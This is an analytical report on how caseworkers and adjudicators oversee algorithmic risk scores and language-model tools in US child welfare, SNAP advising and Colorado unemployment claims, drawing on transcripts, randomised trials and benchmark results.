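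In Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, two or three teams meet each morning to agree on which of the previous day's reports to investigate. Each team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers. In February 2019 the county gave them a score from 1 to 20 that predicts removal from home, as Allegheny County's does. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), written by the tool's developers, describes how teams were meant to use it. The team looks up the family's history, reads the report, discusses it and reaches a decision before opening the score. It can then change that decision. The county had worried that teams who saw a high score first would investigate without further thought, and it chose this order after trying both in a four-week pilot.

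The developers had reason to think the score would change some decisions. They calculated scores for children reported in 2016 and early 2017, before the tool existed. The county had investigated 46% of the children with a score of 1, and only 0.3% of those entered foster care within two years. It had screened out more than 40% of the children with a score of 20, and 27% of those were reported again and placed in foster care within two years. That rate is high, but it doesn't prove the screen-outs were mistakes, because the first report may have contained nothing the county could act on.

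Martin Eiermann, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman obtained video of 52 meetings, 41 of which had saved properly. The transcripts cover 207 reports. Only some of these had a score, because the county was running a randomised trial at the time. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the new allegation and nearly three on the first discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including any talk about the score.

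### Agreement, shrugs and explanations

Teams moved on when the score matched their decision. Caseworkers who had decided to screen out a report and then saw a low score remarked that it "makes sense" or "sounds about right". Wildeman and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning a score that supported the team's decision.

Mid-range scores frustrated the teams. One team that was torn over a complicated report opened the score, found an 8, and was no closer to a decision. A caseworker in another meeting called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another caseworker called such scores "useless".

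The screen also showed how often children with each score later entered foster care, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. Teams could have used these percentages to agree on what level of risk justified a visit, but they discussed only the number out of 20. That number is a ranking. Each score covers a twentieth of the children reported across greater Denver, so a 12 puts a child above at least 55% of them. The teams seem to have read it instead as a scale from "leave alone" to "investigate", with the middle meaning "undecided". Their impatience was partly justified, because the chance of foster care differs only moderately between neighboring middle scores.

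Teams talked most about scores that differed from their own judgment, and mainly to explain the difference away. They said the tool relied too much on old history, gave too much weight to particular factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. One team screened out a report despite a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were "from the past" and the county had already investigated them. Sometimes caseworkers guessed the score before opening it. One guessed 8 and said "I'm gonna stick with 8" after hearing that the score was 15 and asking about the family's history.

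Many of these explanations were sensible. The score did not take the new allegation into account, so a team that had just read about a mother injuring her child had good reason to investigate whatever the score was. Four times, a team defended a screen-out by saying that the family already had a social worker or that a parent had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor.

### Two decisions that changed

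A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In the first, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's cuts again and urged the others to reconsider. The cuts might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, one member said, "I don't feel comfortable", and the team messaged the colleagues who had the open report to propose a single investigation covering both.

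Wildeman and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated more often when the score was higher, and found no association (p = 0.72). The test is imprecise, because for two children ten points apart, the estimate is compatible with the odds of investigation being anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher for the child with the higher score. The lack of an association also doesn't prove that the score had no influence. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams with a score apparently chose different families without favouring those with high scores. The conversations are better evidence. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

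The caseworkers knew that researchers were watching and may have worked harder than usual to show their own reasoning. Wildeman and colleagues think this probably had little effect, because the caseworkers did not know what the researchers were looking for and chatted freely about their personal lives.

### What three hours of training left out

All screening staff had three hours of training before the tool went live. Trainers explained what a risk model is, how the developers had built this one and how well it predicted. They spent much of the time on policy, explaining that the score did not determine the decision or reflect the new allegation, and that investigators would not see it. Staff then practised on anonymised reports.

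Not every caseworker understood the tool. One took a high score to mean that "there's a lot of risk factors". Others admitted that they had not read the training materials, did not know which records the tool used, or did not understand what the score meant. Usually one person in the room could explain the score.

The teams' clearest mistake was assuming that the tool looked up parents' court records, as they did themselves. The tool used child welfare and public benefits data but not parents' criminal histories. In one meeting, a caseworker explained a low score by saying that the family's only history was a single drink-driving charge. The caseworker was right that the score missed the family's recent troubles, but the tool had no record of the charge.

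This kind of mistake can lead a team to discount good evidence. Suppose a father has several convictions and the child's score is 18. A team that thinks the convictions produced the score will set the score aside because it has already considered the convictions. But the 18 must have come from something else, perhaps earlier reports about the child, so it is a separate reason for concern. The mistake is also dangerous when the score is low, because the team may conclude that the score already accounts for the convictions and that they don't matter much.

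Staff had been more enthusiastic about the score in rehearsal. About three months before the launch, the developers held mock meetings with recent cases. Participants strongly agreed that the score helped teams think more critically, and several times they identified how they would have thought differently without it. But the rehearsals had two things that the daily meetings lacked. The developers had included cases where the score and the county's decision disagreed. They also told participants afterwards what had happened to the family, whereas a real team that dismissed a score of 19 went straight on to the next report.

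### The trial behind the transcripts

The filmed meetings were part of a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who did not help develop the tool, published the results in 2025. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, and they screened out low-risk reports at least as often as teams without it. Wildeman and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive and think a high score may make staff more afraid of missing a child in danger. Both changed decisions in the transcripts fit this explanation, because each time a high score moved the team towards investigating.

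Caseworkers also had a more practical reason to take high scores seriously. One team that decided to screen out a report worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". The county did plan to have managers review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to screen out.

The trial found a small reduction in discussion time, but the trial was too small to detect any effect on what later happened to the children. Grimon and Mills attribute this to disruption from the pandemic and the way the county randomised. Douglas County assigned whole teams to have the score or not, and a team's habits affect every report it discusses, so researchers learn less from five reports in one meeting than from five in separate meetings. The trial does not show whether the teams were right to keep their first decisions.

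### A county where the score appeared only in the morning

A much larger dataset comes from another county in the western United States, whose case management system could display a risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this accidental difference to study the score's effects. Vaithianathan led the development of the Douglas County tool, so this is not an outside evaluation.

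From December 2021, the supervisor leading a morning session could open a similar score, shown with a colour from green to red. The team had an hour for up to four reports. The data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 observations, each for one child named in one report.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk children and moved some families from a formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. It made little difference for higher-risk children, and the effects faded even though teams consulted the score more often over time. They suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the score or come to disregard it. The tool's predictions may also have become less accurate.

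The morning-only display is a weaker test of the score's effect than a randomised trial because it lacks a baseline. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%. Some of this gap presumably has nothing to do with the score, because the reports that reach morning and afternoon teams differ. Researchers can't tell how much without knowing how big the gap was before the tool arrived, and unreliable timestamps make it impossible to identify which earlier reports went to morning sessions. Haim and Vaithianathan call their method difference-in-differences, the technique Wu and Meyer used in Indiana, but write in their discussion of limitations that the timestamps ruled that technique out.

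The main analysis of screening decisions uses only 6,845 of the observations. It compares cases where the team consulted the score with cases where it did not, and teams may have chosen to consult it for the more worrying families. The paper also describes several results in contradictory ways.

| When teams consulted the score | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of low-risk children | Increased | Decreased |
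| Investigations overall | More common (46% against 39%) | Less common |
| New reports about the same child within two years | More common (56% against 51%) | Less common (by 3 points) |

The detailed figures support "decreased" for low-risk children. With every control included, investigation rates for children in the "low" category were about 9 percentage points lower when teams consulted the score. They were only 2 points lower in the "very low" category, and the difference between the two categories is barely significant. An appendix compares cases by whether the score was *available*, which is fairer because teams could not choose that. When it was available, investigation rates were about 4 points lower in the two lowest categories and about 5 points higher in the "high" category. The increase in the "high" category is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the score affected only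 low-risk children.

The apparent fall in new reports may not be real. The tool came into use less than two years before the data end. If the count of new reports comes from the same data, no child whose team used the score had a full two years in which to be reported again.

One result does resemble the Douglas County teams' interest in extreme scores. Haim and Vaithianathan compared children just below and just above the points where the display changes colour, whose predicted risk is almost identical. Teams were more likely to investigate, and to do so formally, when the colour changed from orange to red. Most of the other colour changes made no difference. The step from "very low" to "low" went with *fewer* investigations, which makes no sense as a response to risk and suggests that some of these jumps are chance.

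### Evidence that workers defer

*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national child protection data from 2010 to 2023, argues nearly the opposite. It reports that agencies adopting predictive screening did not investigate more often, but the share of allegations they confirmed fell substantially. Its explanation is that workers short of time default to the tool's recommendation and come to spend their effort on verification and exceptions instead of analysing the case.

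National figures cannot show what workers were thinking, and other changes, such as a stricter standard for confirming an allegation, could produce the same fall. The transcripts are much more direct evidence, but they come from only one county. Douglas County's teams had a familiar procedure, several people in the room and a rule that they decide first. A screener working alone through a queue of calls has none of these and might well defer more. Wildeman and colleagues suggest that the established procedure may have discouraged deference.

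Caseworkers can also resist a tool without openly disagreeing with it, and a count of overrides would miss this. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers who altered entries in a mandatory assessment so that foster parents would be paid more. They may have had good reasons, such as keeping a child in a stable home. But the file then doesn't match what the caseworker believes about the child's needs, and the next worker to open it cannot tell.

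### Independent judgement, or an untested first view

The Douglas County transcripts can be read as a success for human oversight. Green feared that workers would defer to algorithms, but these workers did not. They knew the score did not account for the allegation, they often had specific reasons for departing from the score, and they showed no hostility to the tool. If the score had been badly wrong about a family, it would probably have done little damage.

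But a team that always keeps its first decision gets the same protection without checking anything. Suppose a team is right in 80% of cases and a tool in 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the team ignores the tool, it will still "catch" 80% of the tool's errors, because it was already right in those cases. It will also reject 20% of the tool's correct outputs. Final accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.8, the same as without the tool the agency paid for. A high catch rate can therefore come from careful checking or from ignoring the tool.

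The teams' criticism of the score suggests that they were not taking it seriously. Their main objection was that it reflected a family's history and ignored the present. They saw this problem when they wanted to investigate, but accepted a low score as confirmation when they had decided to screen a family out. The objection applies in both cases, because a family with no earlier reports tends to get a low score however serious the new allegation is.

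However, a team that has read the allegation usually has more information than the tool, so it would be odd for the team to change many of its decisions because of a score based on old records. Two changes may even be about right. Nobody can say how many decisions should have changed, because Wildeman and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards.

The county could find out with a test like Grimon and Mills's, which looks at what happens to the children whom teams screen out. Before the tool, 27% of screened-out children with a score of 20 were soon reported again and placed in foster care. That share should now be lower for teams that have the score than for teams that don't. If it is the same, the teams' explanations for setting the score aside have probably not protected anyone.

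## A benefits chatbot tested on caseworkers in Los Angeles

A question about SNAP rules usually has a right answer, so researchers can show caseworkers a wrong answer and count how many correct it. Nobody could do this with the risk scores in Douglas County. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers did much better with a chatbot's suggestions than without them, but they corrected fewer than one in five of the wrong suggestions.

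All the participants were advisers, who often help clients with a dozen or more programmes, so few can become expert in any one. Government adjudicators have more training on SNAP.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers built a bank of 770 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They used federal quality control records to identify common mistakes by government staff, had the language model GPT-4 draft questions about those mistakes, and had at least two experienced SNAP auditors confirm each answer.

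Between May and July 2025, each adviser answered 45 of these questions online. A card beside each question described the client. In one question, a client over 60 who receives disability or retirement benefits wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. This client can deduct it, but a younger client with no legal disability could not. The answers to four of the 45 questions depended on details like these about the client.

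A control group of 31 advisers saw only the card and the question. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, which appeared gradually as though a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had collected the suggestions from two older OpenAI models beforehand, choosing the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible incorrect one. They varied the number of incorrect suggestions from 0 to 21, which produced ten levels of accuracy from 53% to 100%.

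The suggestions did not quote or cite the rules, and the researchers asked everyone not to use Google or other tools. The experiment therefore measures how many errors advisers can catch from their own knowledge. They might catch more at work, where they can look up a rule, or fewer if a client is waiting.

### Better than no help, worse than the chatbot

| Suggestions | Advisers | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Advisers' accuracy |
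|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93% correct) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High quality (96–100% correct) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

*The third column is calculated from the number of advisers at each of the ten levels.*

The questions were deliberately hard, and guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. Even the low-quality suggestions raised accuracy by 8 points. However, all three groups would have scored higher on average by accepting every suggestion: 6 points higher with low-quality suggestions and 22 points higher with high-quality ones.

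Once the chatbot was more than about 80% accurate, further improvements did little to raise the advisers' own accuracy, because they kept rejecting correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The problem was worst on hard questions. Advisers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of those correctly, compared with 22% without help.

"Plateau" may be too strong. One of the paper's regressions fits a straight line, in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds about 0.57 points to the advisers' accuracy. The line predicts scores of 57%, 71% and 77% for the three groups, very close to the actual results. The advisers may therefore have kept improving as the chatbot did, but at little more than half the rate. Either way, an agency that pays to raise its chatbot's accuracy from 87% to 98% should expect its advisers' accuracy to rise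 by only a few points.

### What a wrong suggestion does

For 35 of the questions, the researchers showed some of the advisers an incorrect suggestion. This allows a comparison of how advisers did on the same questions with no suggestion, a correct one and an incorrect one. The last column of the table gives the accuracy a chatbot needs before it helps advisers more than it hurts them.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
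|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Incorrect suggestions reduced accuracy most on the easy questions. Advisers answered three-quarters of these correctly without help, but only 30% when the chatbot was wrong. Many advisers must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. On hard questions, their unaided accuracy was lower and so had less room to fall, and correct suggestions tripled it.

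The break-even point is the chatbot accuracy, *p*, at which the earlier formula for final accuracy equals *u*, the advisers' accuracy without help. Here *k* and *c* are the table's figures for correct and incorrect suggestions:

p×k + (1−p)×c = u

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (u−c) / (k−c)

For all 35 questions, this is (38.0 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. For the easy questions, it is (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%. So a mediocre chatbot can help advisers with questions they mostly get wrong, but it must be quite accurate to help with those they mostly get right.

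Based on the same numbers, the advisers' checking across the 35 questions was more accurate than copying the chatbot only when the chatbot was right less than about 41% of the time. Above that level, the advisers introduced more errors than they fixed. This is the pattern Green described, with evidence from social services.

On easy questions, an adviser and a chatbot can do worse together than either would alone. Suppose the chatbot is right 75% of the time, the same as the unaided advisers. With the acceptance and catch rates in the table, advisers using it would be right 71% of the time.

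These break-even figures are rough. The figure for easy questions rests on only four questions and is probably somewhat too high. The researchers ranked questions by how well the control group had done, and on average only about 16 people in that group answered each one, so a question could count as easy partly because a few people guessed well. That would overstate how much advisers know without help. The incorrect suggestions were also the most plausible ones available, so advisers might catch more of a real chatbot's errors.

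The calculation also assumes that advisers accept suggestions at the same rate however accurate the chatbot is. That was roughly true during the experiment, but advisers who use a chatbot for months may learn when to trust it.

The 35 questions were harder than the rest. For all 45 questions, unaided accuracy was 49% and the break-even on the regression line is about 48%. The least accurate chatbot in the experiment was just above that level, so it makes sense that none of the three groups did worse than the control group.

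### Advisers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one

After the test, advisers estimated what percentage of the suggestions had been correct. Their average estimate was 76%, while the true average was about 86%. More importantly, their estimates were almost unrelated to the actual accuracy of the chatbot they had seen. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

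The advisers' behaviour fits this. Those with a poor chatbot did not follow it significantly less often than those with a good one, and they showed no sign of becoming warier as the errors accumulated. Some advisers were generally more inclined to agree than others, and the best predictor of whether someone would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones.

Advisers who thought the chatbot was accurate tended to score higher, but not necessarily because they were better judges. Even the worst chatbot was right slightly more often than the average unaided adviser, so trusting it would usually help.

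Participants had been doing the job for about four years on average. Among those who saw suggestions, more years of experience were not associated with higher scores, so an agency cannot assume that its longest-serving advisers will catch the errors that newer ones miss.

Participants seem more likely to have missed incorrect suggestions through lack of knowledge than through inattention, since advisers could not reliably answer most of these questions on their own. In the middle of the test, 37% of participants failed an attention check, which was an instruction to select a particular answer they would not otherwise have chosen. But those who passed corrected only 21% of the incorrect suggestions, barely more than the 19% for all participants.

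The suggestions did not significantly change how long advisers took, which was typically 37 or 38 seconds a question. A little over half of the advisers with suggestions reported high or very high mental effort, compared with 61% of the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking a suggestion apparently took about as long as answering without one. Using a real chatbot would probably take longer, because the adviser would have to type the question and might need to rephrase it.

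### Nava's pilot: moderate use that declined

The experiment grew out of a real chatbot built by Nava, a public-services technology company where one of the paper's authors works. Nava's chatbot searches a set of approved policy documents and shows its sources. It answered 85% of the experiment's multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked open questions, as an adviser would, its accuracy fell to 76%. It often dwelt on minor details and did not answer the question.

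Nava tested the chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. It was part of the Benefit Navigator, a website that advisers were already using to work out which benefits a client might get. The full evaluation, listed as Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, is best known for finding that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40% on average.

That figure comes from the experiment, where the suggestions were written in advance, and not from the pilot. It is also a relative increase. Average accuracy rose from 49% without suggestions to 70% with them, which is 21 percentage points, or 44% of the starting level. Nava PBC (2026) puts the relative increase at 42%. The starting level was also artificially low, because the control group could not look anything up. We don't know how many participants would have found the right answer on Google at work,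 so the experiment doesn't show how much a chatbot adds to the tools advisers already have.

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues), Nava's summary of the evaluation, reports that newer staff benefited most. The experiment's results on experience do not clearly support this claim. It is still plausible, because newer staff presumably find more questions hard, and suggestions helped most with hard questions.

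About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot during the pilot. They sent it an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. When asked whether they would recommend it to colleagues, 40% were enthusiastic. The net score, which is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, was 11, so about 29% were critics. The pilot was too small to establish whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome.

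Some advisers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot was there, according to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025). Others felt they already knew the answer, or found it quicker to give the client a phone number than to use the chatbot. Some worried that the rules in its answers were out of date and asked for a "last updated" date on each answer. The chatbot also couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines.

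Low use of the chatbot in the pilot is not necessarily a failure. In the experiment, a suggestion appeared beside every question, including those advisers could have answered alone, while in the pilot they decided when to ask. If they mostly asked when they were unsure, they would have got help with the hard questions and avoided much of the harm on the easy ones. But an adviser who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to open the chatbot.

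### How accurate current models are

The models that wrote the suggestions are now well out of date. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests language models on questions that SNAP clients ask, is a better guide to current accuracy. In June 2026, the best of the 12 models in its first study scored 68.1%. By 12 October, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%.

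These scores can't be compared directly with the break-even figures. In the experiment, each answer was either right or wrong, while Vals AI checks each answer against about seven criteria written with SNAP experts and reports the share that the model meets. An answer can miss two criteria and still contain the right information for the client, or meet most of them and be wrong about the point that matters. Another language model grades the answers. Its grades matched the experts' on 80.6% of the criteria that both graded, and were usually stricter where they differed.

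In one published conversation, a client in Missouri whose SNAP case had closed asked how long the remaining money would stay on the benefit card. States can remove unused benefits either about nine months after paying them out or only after about nine months without any purchases. The model explained both rules but could not find out which one Missouri used. It reported that the state's policy memos were behind a password and advised the client to plan for the stricter rule. Missouri did use the stricter rule, so the advice was sound, but the answer passed only three of five checks.

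The quality of the answers also depended heavily on whether the model had details of the client's circumstances. In the first study, models that had to answer without searching the web or asking the client follow-up questions met 28% of the criteria on average. Web search alone raised this to 33%, follow-up questions alone to 53%, and both together to 58%. An adviser who leaves out a client's age or disability may therefore get a worse answer, even from a model that has accurate information about the rules, unless the model asks for the missing details.

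Models did worst where local offices set their own procedures, rules had recently changed, or several rules applied at once. Advisers may struggle with many of the same questions, which would make it hard for them to catch these errors.

Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, about six points below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that replaces the model behind its chatbot should retest the chatbot on SNAP questions.

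### A tool for the staff who decide claims

In May 2026, Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for government, announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to develop tools for caseworkers. The first is the SNAP Policy Navigator, which uses Anthropic's Claude models to answer questions about federal, state and county rules. It draws on regulations, state manuals and policy directives, and its answers cite their sources and suggest next steps, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). Access to state manuals could help with gaps like the one in Missouri, if the state supplies them.

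Jana Rhyu of Code for America told Route Fifty that the caseworker gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility". In practice, an answer about policy can come close to deciding eligibility. For example, full-time students usually can't get SNAP, but a student who cares for a child under six is exempt. If an adjudicator asks whether a student with a three-year-old can be included in a household and the tool wrongly answers no, the adjudicator will probably deny the claim unless they already know the exemption or read the source.

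The Los Angeles results may not apply to adjudicators, and nobody has run the same experiment on them. Adjudicators specialise in fewer programmes than the advisers, so they should know the answers to more of the questions, and a chatbot would have to be more accurate to help them. The figures for easy questions suggest that it would need to be right about 81% of the time to help a group that gets 75% of the same questions right unaided. But adjudicators might catch more of the chatbot's errors than the advisers did, which would lower that threshold.

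Errors also have different consequences in the two jobs. An adviser who wrongly tells a client that they qualify may waste the client's time, but an adjudicator still has to examine the application. A client wrongly told that they do not qualify may never apply, and so has no denial to appeal. An adjudicator's mistake directly affects the household's benefit and remains in effect unless the household appeals or a later review finds it.

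States have a strong reason to want such a tool because the federal budget law of July 2025 changed many SNAP rules and tied some of the states' costs to their payment error rates. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* describes the Navigator as the partnership's first pilot and stresses that its answers are reliable and up to date. The pilot could include some test cases with answers known to be wrong, to find out whether adjudicators notice the errors.

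## Colorado's unemployment office: a drafting tool that saved no time

Colorado's labor department and researchers at Stanford University tested a tool that drafted questions that adjudicators could freely edit, whereas the chatbot in Los Angeles gave advisers answers to accept or reject. The adjudicators edited most of the drafts, and their edits improved them. But the finished questionnaires were no better than the ones they wrote without the tool, and took about as long to write.

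### Finding out why a job ended

American unemployment insurance pays people who earned enough beforehand and lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Someone who quit can still qualify if they had a reason the law accepts, such as caring for a sick relative. When the claimant's account and the employer's differ, the adjudicator questions one or both, usually in writing. For example, if a claimant mentions in passing that the workplace was understaffed and unsafe, the adjudicator has to find out what the danger was and whether it meets the legal test.

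Replies can take weeks, and a vague question may lead to another round. Magesh and colleagues watched adjudicators and found this one of the most tedious parts of the job. Many kept their own banks of questions, for example in Excel, and copied them into the case system and adapted them to each claim.

Writing good questions takes a long time to learn. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that official training typically lasts six to eight weeks, but one employee of California's agency still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. The US Department of Labor audits a sample of each state's decisions every quarter and takes off points for inadequate fact-finding, among other faults. A state meets the federal standard if three-quarters of the sample pass. From 2010 to 2019, states met it only 52% of the time.

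### How the tool worked

The tool used two language models. The first read the claim and the employer's response and suggested topics to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator chose among these and could add instructions, such as a limit on the number of questions. The second model then drafted the questions in separate text boxes, and the adjudicator could edit or delete them or write new ones.

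The researchers trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples based on questions written by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. Even these adjudicators had often written in a hurry, so before training, a larger model corrected the questions' grammar and made them more specific.

Claimants' records could not leave the department's secure system, so the researchers could not use commercial models that run on a vendor's servers. They used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It was released in 2024 and was small even by that year's standards. A Labor Department official told Nextgov (*Labor Department experiments with AI in unemployment systems*, 2024) that the aim was to learn how models could be used in a low-risk setting, not to build something for production.

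### Eight adjudicators and 200 old claims

The trial used 200 historical claims, all involving an employee who had quit. Eight adjudicators each worked through about ten claims a week, alternating between a week with the tool and a week without it. Two adjudicators handled each claim with the tool and two without. This design let the researchers compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool, which matters because adjudicators differ so much. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and did not finish, so the trial produced 788 drafts rather than 800.

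Six reviewers from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim. They did not know who or what had written each one, and chose the one that would be better to send to a real person. Some pairs included the tool's unedited draft, or the questionnaire the department had sent when it first handled the claim.

### Four seconds

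Adjudicators took an average of four seconds less per claim with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.8). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly half a minute in either direction. A saving of several minutes per claim is therefore very unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one.

On average, the tool saved no time, but its effect differed between easy and complex claims. Adjudicators finished slightly more claims in under two minutes when they had the tool, mostly claims that would have been quick anyway. The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.1), but it fits what the adjudicators told the researchers. They said the tool helped them confirm that there was little to ask on easy claims. It also produced drafts quickly for complex claims, but they spent the time saved focusing those drafts on the details that mattered.

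SNAP offices have had a similar experience with simpler software. In 2021 Connecticut introduced a rule-based bot that prepared benefit renewals for its staff. Ho and colleagues report that it saved time mostly on the simplest cases, while the average number of days to a decision rose. Officials thought poor training had led workers to distrust the bot and repeat its work. (Days to a decision is a crude measure, because it also depends on how quickly clients reply.)

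The tool lengthened questionnaires from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3 (p = 0.002). This gave claimants and employers more to answer, and the reviewers saw no overall gain in quality to justify it. Adjudicators sent questions on 87% of claims with or without the tool.

| Questionnaires compared | What reviewers preferred | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool and adjudicators without it | No clear preference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
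| Adjudicators with the tool and unedited drafts | Adjudicators with the tool (p < 0.001) | 202 |
| Unedited drafts and historical questionnaires | Unedited drafts 54%, historical 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Adjudicators without the tool and historical questionnaires | Adjudicators 56%, historical 26% (p = 0.001) | 105 |

The second row is encouraging for human oversight because Colorado's adjudicators improved on their tool's drafts. This was presumably because they were better than the tool to begin with, since reviewers preferred what they wrote unaided to the unedited drafts. In Los Angeles, by contrast, advisers who checked a reasonably accurate chatbot ended up less accurate than the chatbot alone.

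Magesh and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance, since adjudicators left only 22% of drafts unchanged and discarded only 1%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody planted errors in the drafts and the trial did not measure what share of errors adjudicators caught. The unchanged 22% may have been excellent, or adjudicators may have missed their errors. Omissions would be especially easy to miss, since an adjudicator can edit every sentence of a draft without noticing that it does not address whether the claimant complained to a manager before quitting.

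### Why unedited drafts beat the old questionnaires

Giving adjudicators the tool's drafts didn't improve their work, even if the drafts were better than the department's old questionnaires, because these adjudicators already wrote better ones without help.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for that. The eight may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator, since the department chose them partly for their interest and availability. The conditions were also unusually good, with no backlog and all the relevant information on one screen. Finally, the eight may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

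The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from the conditions. Comparing the participants' drafts with their own earlier work would have shown this, but the researchers sensibly left out any claim that one of the eight had originally handled, because an adjudicator might have remembered it.

The tool's advantage over the old questionnaires is also uncertain. It is based on 90 comparisons and falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper says at one point that the tool "significantly outperformed" the historical baseline. Some of the advantage may come from better prose, because the researchers had cleaned up the writing in the training examples.

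Ordinary conditions in Colorado are much harder than those in the trial. In the year to June 2025, 64% of claimants who received benefits got their first payment on time, up from 40% but below the target of 87%, according to the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Performance Plan FY 2025-26*. The average wait had fallen from 45 days to 25, but the department still reported staff shortages and reduced funding.

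Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to be most useful under this kind of strain, especially when an agency hires many inexperienced people at once. That is plausible, because rushed adjudicators working without it may write something closer to the old questionnaires, and the unedited drafts seem to have been better than those. But rushed adjudicators also have less time to edit. Nobody has tested this, but if backlog pressure raised the share of drafts sent unchanged from 22% to, say, 70%, the department would lose much of the improvement from editing, though the result might still be better than what it sent before.

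### The two adjudicators who improved

Two of the adjudicators said the tool "often" showed them topics they would otherwise have missed. These two asked an average of 1.1 more questions with the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted questionnaires to the ones they wrote alone (p < 0.001, 96 comparisons). Reviewers had rated the pair's unassisted work below their colleagues', but this gap disappeared with the tool. The tool made no discernible difference to the quality of the other adjudicators' work.

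Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool could make decisions more consistent by helping less experienced staff. A claimant's benefit should not depend on which adjudicator handles the claim, so this would be a gain even if the tool did not help the best adjudicators.

But the researchers grouped the adjudicators by their answers to a survey question, not by experience, and two people are a very small sample, however many questionnaires they write. The finding is still believable because the results are consistent. The people whose unaided work was weakest said the tool showed them new topics, and when they had it, they asked more questions and got better reviews. Similarly, in the Los Angeles experiment, correct suggestions helped most on the questions that advisers could seldom answer alone.

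Suggested topics most help adjudicators who would otherwise have missed them. Those adjudicators are probably also the least likely to notice when the tool misses a topic, which is a problem for oversight.

### Useful, but not faster

In the survey, all eight adjudicators called the tool somewhat or very useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two sometimes, and five rated its draft questions very good or excellent. A department that relied on this survey would probably have bought the tool. The comparison with historical questionnaires would also have supported buying it. Only the weeks without the tool showed that the adjudicators did just as well on their own.

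Only half of the adjudicators thought the tool saved them time, so they were not badly mistaken about its speed. One wrote that it was "pretty cool overall" but perhaps not much of a timesaver. When they called it useful, they may have meant that it gave them a starting point or reassured them that they had covered everything. The trial did not measure mental effort, so the tool may have made the work less tiring without making it shorter, which could matter for burnout. The adjudicators may also have been inclined to like the tool, since they were interested enough to join the trial.

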